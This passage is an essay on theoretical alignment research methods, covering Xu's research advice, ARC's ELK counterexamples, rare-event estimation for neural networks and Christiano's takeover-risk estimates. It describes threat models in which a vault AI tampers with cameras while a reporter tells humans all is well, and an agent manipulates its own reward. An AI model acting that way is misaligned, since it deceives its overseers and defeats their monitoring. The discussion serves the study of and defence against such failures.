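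Stating the goal more exactly also makes failures easier to find. Xu's example is a sorting algorithm that must use fewer than $2n\log_2 n$ comparisons on a list of $n$ items. Xu says you can probably check this by trying the list [4, 2, 1, 3]. It is harder to check whether an algorithm is $O(n\log n)$, meaning that for large $n$ it needs at most a constant multiple of $n\log n$ comparisons, but that is still much easier than checking whether it is "fast enough".

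The arithmetic, which is not in Xu's essay, supports the point about precision better than it supports the choice of list. For four items the limit is $2\times4\times2=16$. An algorithm that compares every pair of items once uses $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons, which is only 6, so it passes easily. It still passes at 17 items, with 136 comparisons against a limit of about 139. It first breaks the limit at 18 items:

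$$\frac{18\times17}{2}=153\;>\;2\times18\times\log_2 18\approx150.1.$$

So the exact limit makes any particular failure easy to check, but it doesn't tell the researcher how long a list to try. (For a single item the limit is zero, and no algorithm can use fewer than zero comparisons, so even this precise goal needs a small correction.)

Under the looser $O(n\log n)$ standard, no single list can show that the algorithm fails, because a large enough constant would put any one result within the bound. The researcher has to show that the ratio of $n(n-1)/2$ to $n\log_2 n$ grows without limit. The ratio is about 2 at 18 items, 50 at a thousand and 25,000 at a million.

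### Three attempts to get better labels

The ELK report follows the same loop, but its cases are specified much less precisely. Its baseline fails because a reporter could get a perfect score by imitating the human labels. Christiano and colleagues then try three ways of obtaining labels that such a reporter would get wrong.

First, a trusted human operates the vault, tries to fool another human who is watching, and then labels what really happened. The operator has an advantage because they know the plan. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a human could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9, while the observer checks 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer now gives the wrong answer in training.

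The breaker replies with a reporter that does more computation but still uses only human concepts. It checks all hundred weaknesses and finds number 9. In training it makes a mistake only when the predictor has missed the tampering, and then the direct translator makes the same mistake. After training, the vault's AI might exploit a fact about transistors that no human understands, and this reporter would output that all is well.

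If the problem is that humans don't understand enough, AI assistants could help them understand more. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest and work as well as anyone could hope. With their help, a human operator could stage and label attacks that depend on newly learned physics.

This time the counterexample is that the method may take too much computation. ARC wants a method that needs only a little more computation than training the AI without it. Gradient descent found whatever knowledge improved the predictions, while the assistants have to find knowledge that they can explain to people. There is no reason to expect both processes to learn the same things with the same amount of computation. Christiano and colleagues compare a more powerful future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can also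 explain why a protein folds as it does. The second might take far more computation to train. The bad reporter would then use the best understanding that humans could reach with the computation available, and would miss any attack that relied on knowledge beyond that.

That suggests letting humans benefit from gradient descent directly, through imitative generalization, which here searches over changes to people's model of the world. Ideally, people would keep familiar concepts such as "diamond" and "robber" while adding, say, a better theory of transistors.

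In the worst case, though, the best-predicting model doesn't contain those concepts. People who adopted it could predict every pixel of the video and still not know how to say whether the diamond was there. Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens handing us the code that simulates our universe. After perhaps a few years of study, we might find the right correspondence and recognise ourselves in the code, but the researchers want a description of how anyone would recognise the correspondence for any model they received.

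In the first two rounds, the breaker wins by giving the bad reporter the same understanding as whoever labels the data, so improving the labeller improves the bad reporter too. With imitative generalization, the breaker goes further and makes the labeller unable to answer the question. The rounds leave ARC with the narrower problem of finding the correspondence between the model's concepts and ours, which it calls ontology identification. Xu says that counterexamples like these give a general feel for the fourth mode, but that a researcher would usually want to work more precisely.

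### How hard is it to find a failure?

Xu thinks finding a failing case is generally much easier than the rest of the work, because by then the researcher has a precise algorithm and a precise idea of what it should do. Christiano similarly writes in *My research methodology* that when he can't think of a failure story, he adds detail to the algorithm, which makes a story easier to find.

The Jacobian conjecture is a hard case for this view. It concerns maps that use $n$ polynomials to turn $n$ complex numbers into $n$ others. A map's Jacobian determinant describes how the map stretches space around each point. If the determinant is a nonzero constant, the map can be undone near every point, and the conjecture was that it can then be undone everywhere. Mathematicians knew exactly what a counterexample would look like, but for decades they didn't find one.

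In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions, found with the AI model Claude Fable. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked it with the proof assistant Isabelle. Terence Tao writes it out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). The determinant is always $-2$, yet the map sends three different points to the same place:

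$$F(0,0,-\tfrac14)=F(1,-\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})=F(-1,\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})=(-\tfrac14,0,0).$$

Tao says the counterexample is extremely quick to verify, but he thinks a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it. Its polynomials have degree seven, and more than a thousand coefficients in the determinant have to cancel. The explanation, which came afterwards, starts from the fact that a cubic polynomial with three different linear factors can be split into a linear and a quadratic polynomial in three ways, depending on which factor you separate out. Multiplying the two parts gives the same cubic each time. The counterexample is a version of this multiplication, restricted to the right number of variables.

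So precision can make a counterexample easy to check without making it easy to find. Xu could fairly reply that the Jacobian conjecture is an unusual case, since conjectures that are quickly refuted don't become famous. A new alignment proposal is much more likely to have an obvious flaw. But a proposal that survives the easy objections becomes more like a famous conjecture, and ARC would most want to know whether it works at that stage. A long search that finds no failure is some evidence for the proposal, but the Jacobian conjecture also survived a long search. The same example gives some reason to expect AI to make such searches more productive, at least when the goal is this precise.

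Researchers can also stop a search too early because the calculation becomes unpleasant. Xu advises them to "have courage" and often just do the tedious work, with the mathematician John von Neumann as the model. Halmos (1973), who had been von Neumann's assistant, says that many mathematicians would look for a different counterexample if an infinite series full of awkward exponentials came up. Von Neumann would cheerfully recognise a theta function, a well-studied kind of series, and carry on. His courage evidently came partly from his knowledge of such series. Halmos also says that von Neumann's papers are full of avoidable calculations, which gave other people a chance to publish improvements.

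### Playing the game with probabilities

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, argues in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022) that it is more useful to see the builder and breaker as cooperating than as opponents. Both are trying to find out which proposals work. The breaker mainly guards against accepting a bad plan, while the builder mainly guards against rejecting a good one.

On this view, a helpful counterexample should rule out as many similar proposals as possible. Demski's example is an agent that learns to manipulate its own reward. Any feedback that fits the intended behaviour also fits the goal of getting good feedback, so the objection applies to a large family of training methods. The human simulator is one instance of this objection. A small technical objection can be good news, because it suggests that the breaker found nothing wrong with the general idea.

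Demski also thinks the game works without ARC's worst-case rule. The builder can argue that a plan will probably work and state the assumptions that make a particular failure unlikely. The breaker then asks whether those assumptions are plausible enough, and whether one unlikely failure suggests many others that together are too likely to ignore. In the comments, Demski gives the example of a plan that needs at least one coin flip to come up heads. The objection that they could all come up tails is serious with ten coins, where the chance is 1 in 1,024, but not with billions.

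One commenter objected that the game encourages researchers to keep assuming speculative dangers until they are exploring "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space". The commenter gave the example of an agent that first learns by imitation and then receives rewards for approaching a diamond. The breaker says the agent might learn to care about the reward instead of the diamond. The commenter thought people too often conclude from this that simple reinforcement learning won't work, when they could run experiments to find out which training conditions would cause the failure.

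Demski replied that the builder is allowed to contest any counterexample with this kind of argument, and that researchers should return to an abandoned idea if the alternatives start to look worse. If the dispute depends on something testable, the builder can test it next. The commenter accepted much of this and said the complaint was about how they had seen people play the game. Demski admitted to a bias against experiments, because it is hard to be confident that observations of today's systems will apply to far more capable ones.

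Demski's reply works better for the probabilistic game than for ARC's. Under ARC's worst-case rule, the builder can defend a proposal by showing that a failure is impossible or incoherent, but not by showing that it is rare.

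## Choosing what to work on, and how ARC's own research has moved

### Xu's rules for steering research

A researcher in any of the four modes always has more cases to examine and algorithms to try than they have time for, so *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* includes some rules for deciding what to do next and when to stop.

Xu says that it is common to spend a day or two in one mode, but that he would start to worry after about three days, because the feedback comes from moving between modes. Someone who spends two weeks deciding what they want in toy cases doesn't find out which of those decisions they would revise once they tried to write an algorithm.

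Xu also advises asking "what do I hope to learn?" before starting a calculation or working through an example. Xu thinks unguided exploration is seldom very useful, and that a clear purpose helps people drop work that is fun but unproductive. In the example of two cameras that something can block, a researcher who only wants to know whether "$x$ AND $y$" can be false while the diamond is there needs just one of the truth table's 32 rows, one where a camera is blocked but not hacked. Xu says that even people who are just trying to understand what is going on should pick a specific algorithm or example that confuses them. Xu would go to great, though not unlimited, lengths to avoid work that resembles philosophy.

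When there are several possible next steps, Xu usually prefers breadth-first search, which means trying each of them a little before pursuing any one to the end. Ideas from one direction often help in another, and the researcher spends less time stuck in a dead end. As an invented example, suppose one of three directions would succeed after two days of work, while each of the others would take 15 days to exhaust. A researcher who finishes each direction before starting the next, in random order, would succeed after 17 days on average, compared with five days for one who rotates among them daily. This advantage depends on the good direction yielding results quickly, and Xu adds the condition that one of the steps is good.

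Xu expects that over days and weeks, a researcher will be able to point to concrete examples or algorithms as "units of progress" towards the final goal. A feeling of understanding more doesn't count as progress unless it is grounded in one of these.

The last rule is to know what type of object you are looking for and have a formal list of requirements for it. You can then use any method to find an object that meets them. Xu's standard example is a proof of a particular theorem, since a mathematician can tell when they have found one.

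### Darwin and Faraday

One commenter on *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* argued that these rules would have ruled out some important discoveries. Darwin spent five years on the Beagle, "basically just for fun" in the commenter's words, and noticed on the voyage how animals changed slightly from one part of a continent to the next. Faraday did many of his electrical experiments because they seemed interesting, and they laid the groundwork for Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism.

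The commenter also disputed the demand for visible progress within weeks, citing Darwin as an example. After noticing that species change, Darwin spent about a year and a half trying to work out why. He realised within a few months that breeders change animals by selecting which ones reproduce, but took about another year to see how nature could do the selecting. Meanwhile he read, wrote and talked to breeders, but the commenter says he mostly held onto his confusion.

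The voyage is the weaker of the two Darwin examples because Xu is advising people who already have a task, and Darwin didn't board the Beagle to explain the origin of species. He still collected with a purpose. In *Charles Darwin as a theoretical biologist in the mechanistic tradition*, Penny (2009) argues from Darwin's autobiography and letters that he explicitly formed hypotheses and tested what followed from them. But this doesn't resolve the complaint about the year and a half, because someone can test hypotheses diligently for a year and still have no unit of progress to show. The commenter's examples are also all successes, so we can't use them to estimate how often open-ended exploration succeeds.

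Xu said at the start that the essay describes one way of doing one kind of research. The commenter acknowledged this but worried that readers would forget it after a long list of tips, and thought alignment most needed exploratory work. The disclaimer is a fair answer to anyone who reads Xu as describing science in general, but it doesn't settle whether ARC understood its problem well enough in 2022 for Xu's advice to suit it.

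Another commenter asked whether "days or weeks" is the right timescale for computational complexity theory, for example, or other alignment research. Xu doesn't appear to have answered, since the only replies in the thread that look like Xu's are about typos. Tao's account of mathematics, which Xu quotes at length, suggests that the answer depends on how large a piece of work is being timed. A toy case might take a week, but Tao describes a process lasting years or decades, in which many of the steps are significant papers.

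### What became of ELK

In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues were optimistic about making significant progress on ELK by the end of 2022, either by getting closer to a solution or by understanding more clearly what made the problem difficult.

They soon invited outsiders to play the builder. In *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022), ARC offered $5,000 to $50,000 for training strategies that handled every counterexample it had listed, so that the breaker would need a new one. The list included cases where translating the predictor's concepts into human ones takes arbitrarily large amounts of computation, and cases where no later action would reveal that anyone had tampered with the cameras. ARC suspected that better data would not be enough and that the training loss would have to depend on the model's internal structure.

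ARC reported in March 2022 that it had received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. Nobody won the $50,000 prize, which was reserved for an idea ARC hadn't considered that either seemed promising enough or would take a new idea to break. The smaller prizes meant that a proposal avoided the failures already listed, which is much less than solving ELK.

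In November 2022 Christiano, Eric Neyman and Xu released *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, a paper about an open problem that ARC then called central to its approach to ELK. People often estimate a quantity by treating its parts as unrelated until someone gives them a reason not to. For example, the simplest argument for expecting infinitely many twin primes (primes that differ by two) treats the primality of nearby numbers as roughly independent. ARC wanted a general account of such heuristic arguments, including how to revise an estimate when someone points out a connection between the parts.

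ARC hoped to use them for mechanistic anomaly detection. In the vault, this would mean explaining why the cameras show a diamond during training, then flagging any later case where they show one for a different reason. If the cameras are good enough that the AI can fool them only deliberately, this method should flag a theft hidden by a false picture. The owner would learn that the usual explanation had failed, without having to fully translate the AI's concepts.

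ARC ended 2022 without a solution to ELK or a proof that none exists. But it had come to think that it lacked a way to state why a network behaves as it does. It is debatable whether this was the clearer understanding ARC had hoped for. ARC later described its focus as trying to combine mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal workings of networks, with formal verification, which proves that programs meet their specifications.

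### Matching random sampling

Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Competing with sampling* that ARC had for some time been trying to estimate mathematical quantities mechanistically with "no particular benchmark" for deciding when a method was good enough. They adopted the benchmark of random sampling, which means running a network on many random inputs and averaging the results.

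They want to beat sampling because it is hopeless for very rare events. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions all hold, each with probability one in a million. The catastrophe then has probability $10^{-18}$, so finding it by sampling would take about $10^{18}$ runs. Someone who knew the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately, with about three million runs in total.

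The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that understanding a network's structure should always allow estimates at least as good as those from sampling. Let $f_\theta(x)$ be the output of a network with weights $\theta$ on a random input $x$. An estimator $G$ receives the weights, an explanation $\pi$ of the network's structure and an error tolerance $\varepsilon$. In the time it takes to run the network on $1/\varepsilon^2$ inputs, $G$ must achieve

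$$\big(G(\theta,\pi,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[f_\theta(x)]\big)^2\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}_x[f_\theta(x)].$$

The right-hand side is the expected squared error from averaging that many samples. The explanation can't be much longer than the list of weights, and $G$ must be mechanistic.

Neyman and colleagues point out that this version has a trivial solution, because $\pi$ could contain the answer. They fix it by adding a random question $c$ to the network's input and requiring accuracy on average over $c$, so that the explanation has to help with many questions. Xu describes this kind of revision, in which a precise statement makes a flaw easy to find, and finding it leads to a better statement.

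"Mechanistic" still has no formal definition. Roughly, the estimator must never assume that behaviour it hasn't seen resembles behaviour it has. Suppose we have a rough argument that a function of $n$ bits averages 0, but the function returns 1 on each of a hundred inputs we check. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator with no other information still treats the unchecked inputs as averaging 0, so it gives $100/2^n$. If the function does always return 1, that estimate is far too low, but ARC is betting that there is always a short explanation that would correct it.

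### The result for random networks

A network with random weights has no learned structure to explain, so the estimator doesn't need an explanation, and ARC requires only that its error be small on average over the weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents an estimator that achieves this for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next.

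A single neuron in the first layer illustrates the idea. If the inputs are independent standard Gaussians, the neuron's weighted sum is also Gaussian, with a standard deviation $\sigma$ that can be computed from its weights. If the neuron then applies ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative values with zero, its average output is exactly $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$. Estimating that average by sampling, with a standard error of 1% of its value, would take about 21,400 inputs.

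Later layers are harder because their inputs are no longer Gaussian. Wu and colleagues describe the distribution at each layer by its cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the higher-order ones measure how far the distribution is from a Gaussian. The algorithm starts with the known cumulants of the input and approximates those of each layer in turn, up to some maximum order $K$. Its estimate is the mean it calculates for the last layer.

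A straightforward version of this fails because it drops terms containing high powers of covariances, and some of those terms are large. In a network of width $n$, the covariance between two different neurons is typically around $1/\sqrt n$, or 1/16 at width 256, and its cube is only 1/4096. But a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which doesn't shrink as the network gets wider, so those terms are too large to drop. Wu and colleagues handle them separately and make one further correction. When they tested the algorithm without these adjustments, its error stopped falling with width, as their analysis had predicted.

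For a fixed depth, polynomial activation functions and a small enough error, Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm takes time of order $n/\varepsilon^2$, compared with $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ for sampling. In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, they did worse than sampling once $K$ reached 4. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows at most like $(L/n)^K$ for $L$ hidden layers, which for $K=4$ would allow a sixteenfold increase each time the depth doubles. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but in the current code other overheads take up most of the running time.

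The method was also good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. For events with a probability of around one in 570,000, its relative error was under 30%, using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples would take. That many samples would usually include no such event.

### Trained networks

Cumulant propagation works on networks with random weights because the low-order cumulants matter most. Training can destroy this property, and the networks ARC worries about are trained. *Competing with sampling* reports substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer and a trained output layer, but describes cumulant propagation as unlikely to work on them, since the largest cumulants may be of high order.

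Mike Winer, a researcher at ARC, says in a personal overview of its work that ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type. He adds that good toy examples would be a huge win and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

He hopes to treat a trained network as a typical member of some narrower class, just as a random network is a typical member of the class of all networks. An average-case method might then work on it. This would also connect the new research to the worst-case rule, which ARC still states on its website.

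Finding the right class from the finished weights may be impossible, because most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that its code reveals only its inputs and outputs. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record structure as it appears. Neyman and colleagues conjecture that the explanation can be built this way in at most a constant multiple of the training time.

Mechanistic anomaly detection is further from a result and still lacks a precise conjecture. Winer says he can't begin to articulate how it would work. ARC has mostly put it aside while it tries to understand why models perform well.

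### Does the new target suit Xu's rules better?

ARC's new target seems to fit Xu's rules better than ELK did, though this is an inference, since Neyman and colleagues don't discuss the rules when they explain the change. ARC is looking for an algorithm with stated limits on time and error, and researchers can check a candidate with a proof or an experiment. They also got definite results along the way. Before the work on MLPs, they had solved the problem for the intersection of random half-spaces (regions on one side of a plane), for random logical formulas and for a quantity called the permanent of a random matrix.

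The target also makes breadth-first search easier. Winer suggests asking one academic to extend the MLP work to transformers and another to think about Turing machines. ARC has launched a public contest to improve its estimates for random MLPs. The organisers can measure each entry's error, whereas ARC's earlier ELK contest relied on the judges' discretion.

*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, by a physicist who spent two weeks there in late 2025, describes a similar change. The physicist had found ELK sensible as philosophy but hard to turn into experiments on current models. The daily work in 2025 was "astonishingly concrete". People argued at a whiteboard about combinatorics problems and met regularly to discuss whatever was holding them up. This is the impression of one visitor who hadn't seen ARC work on ELK.

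The comparison has two problems. First, the meaning of "mechanistic" now depends on the researchers' judgment, much as the meaning of "know" did in ELK, although Neyman and colleagues say their opinions about it are strong enough to guide the work. Second, a precise target can still be the wrong one, and ARC could accumulate results about random networks for years without learning how to explain a trained network.

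Neyman writes that progress in 2025 was the fastest he had seen since first interning at ARC in 2022, and he credits most of it to the more specific goal. This supports Xu's advice to define what you are searching for. But ARC adopted this goal about three years after it released the paper on heuristic arguments, and Xu's rules give little help with finding such a goal. ARC may well have had small results every week during that time, but the delay still looks more like Darwin's long confusion than a search for something already defined.

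ARC's record can't show how much Xu's advice affected its research. Xu credited most of the essay to conversations with Christiano, so ARC might have worked the same way even if Xu had never written it. The staff, the problem and the available tools have changed since 2022, and there is no similar group that ignored the advice for comparison. Xu is no longer among the five full-time researchers on ARC's team page.

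### Christiano's bet

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he presents ARC's work as a backup for that case.

The plan depends on two claims. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, which he gives less than even odds. For example, if gradient descent can find a network that plays chess, a similar search would have to be able to find an explanation of how often the network wins. He says ARC can't yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard.

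He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers unnecessary. He also estimates that its work over the next few years would lower the risk of an AI takeover by a relative couple of percent, for instance from 20% to 19.6%. His 2021 estimates for ELK were higher, but ELK is a narrower problem.

Because the bet is specific, Christiano sees "a significant probability" that, if ARC is going to fail, it will find out within 6 to 12 months. This applies Xu's demand for feedback to a whole research programme, on a slower timescale. Christiano also says ARC is prepared to give up on a method that doesn't scale as well as training does.

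ARC's researchers already use AI extensively in their technical work, and Christiano is hiring an automation lead to build better tools and automate as much of that work as possible. Estimation problems seem well suited to this, because a program can test a proposed algorithm by measuring its error. Choosing the problem may be harder to automate. Christiano warns that conceptual research by AI systems may remain "slop" optimised for short-term performance, even when those systems are speeding up much else.
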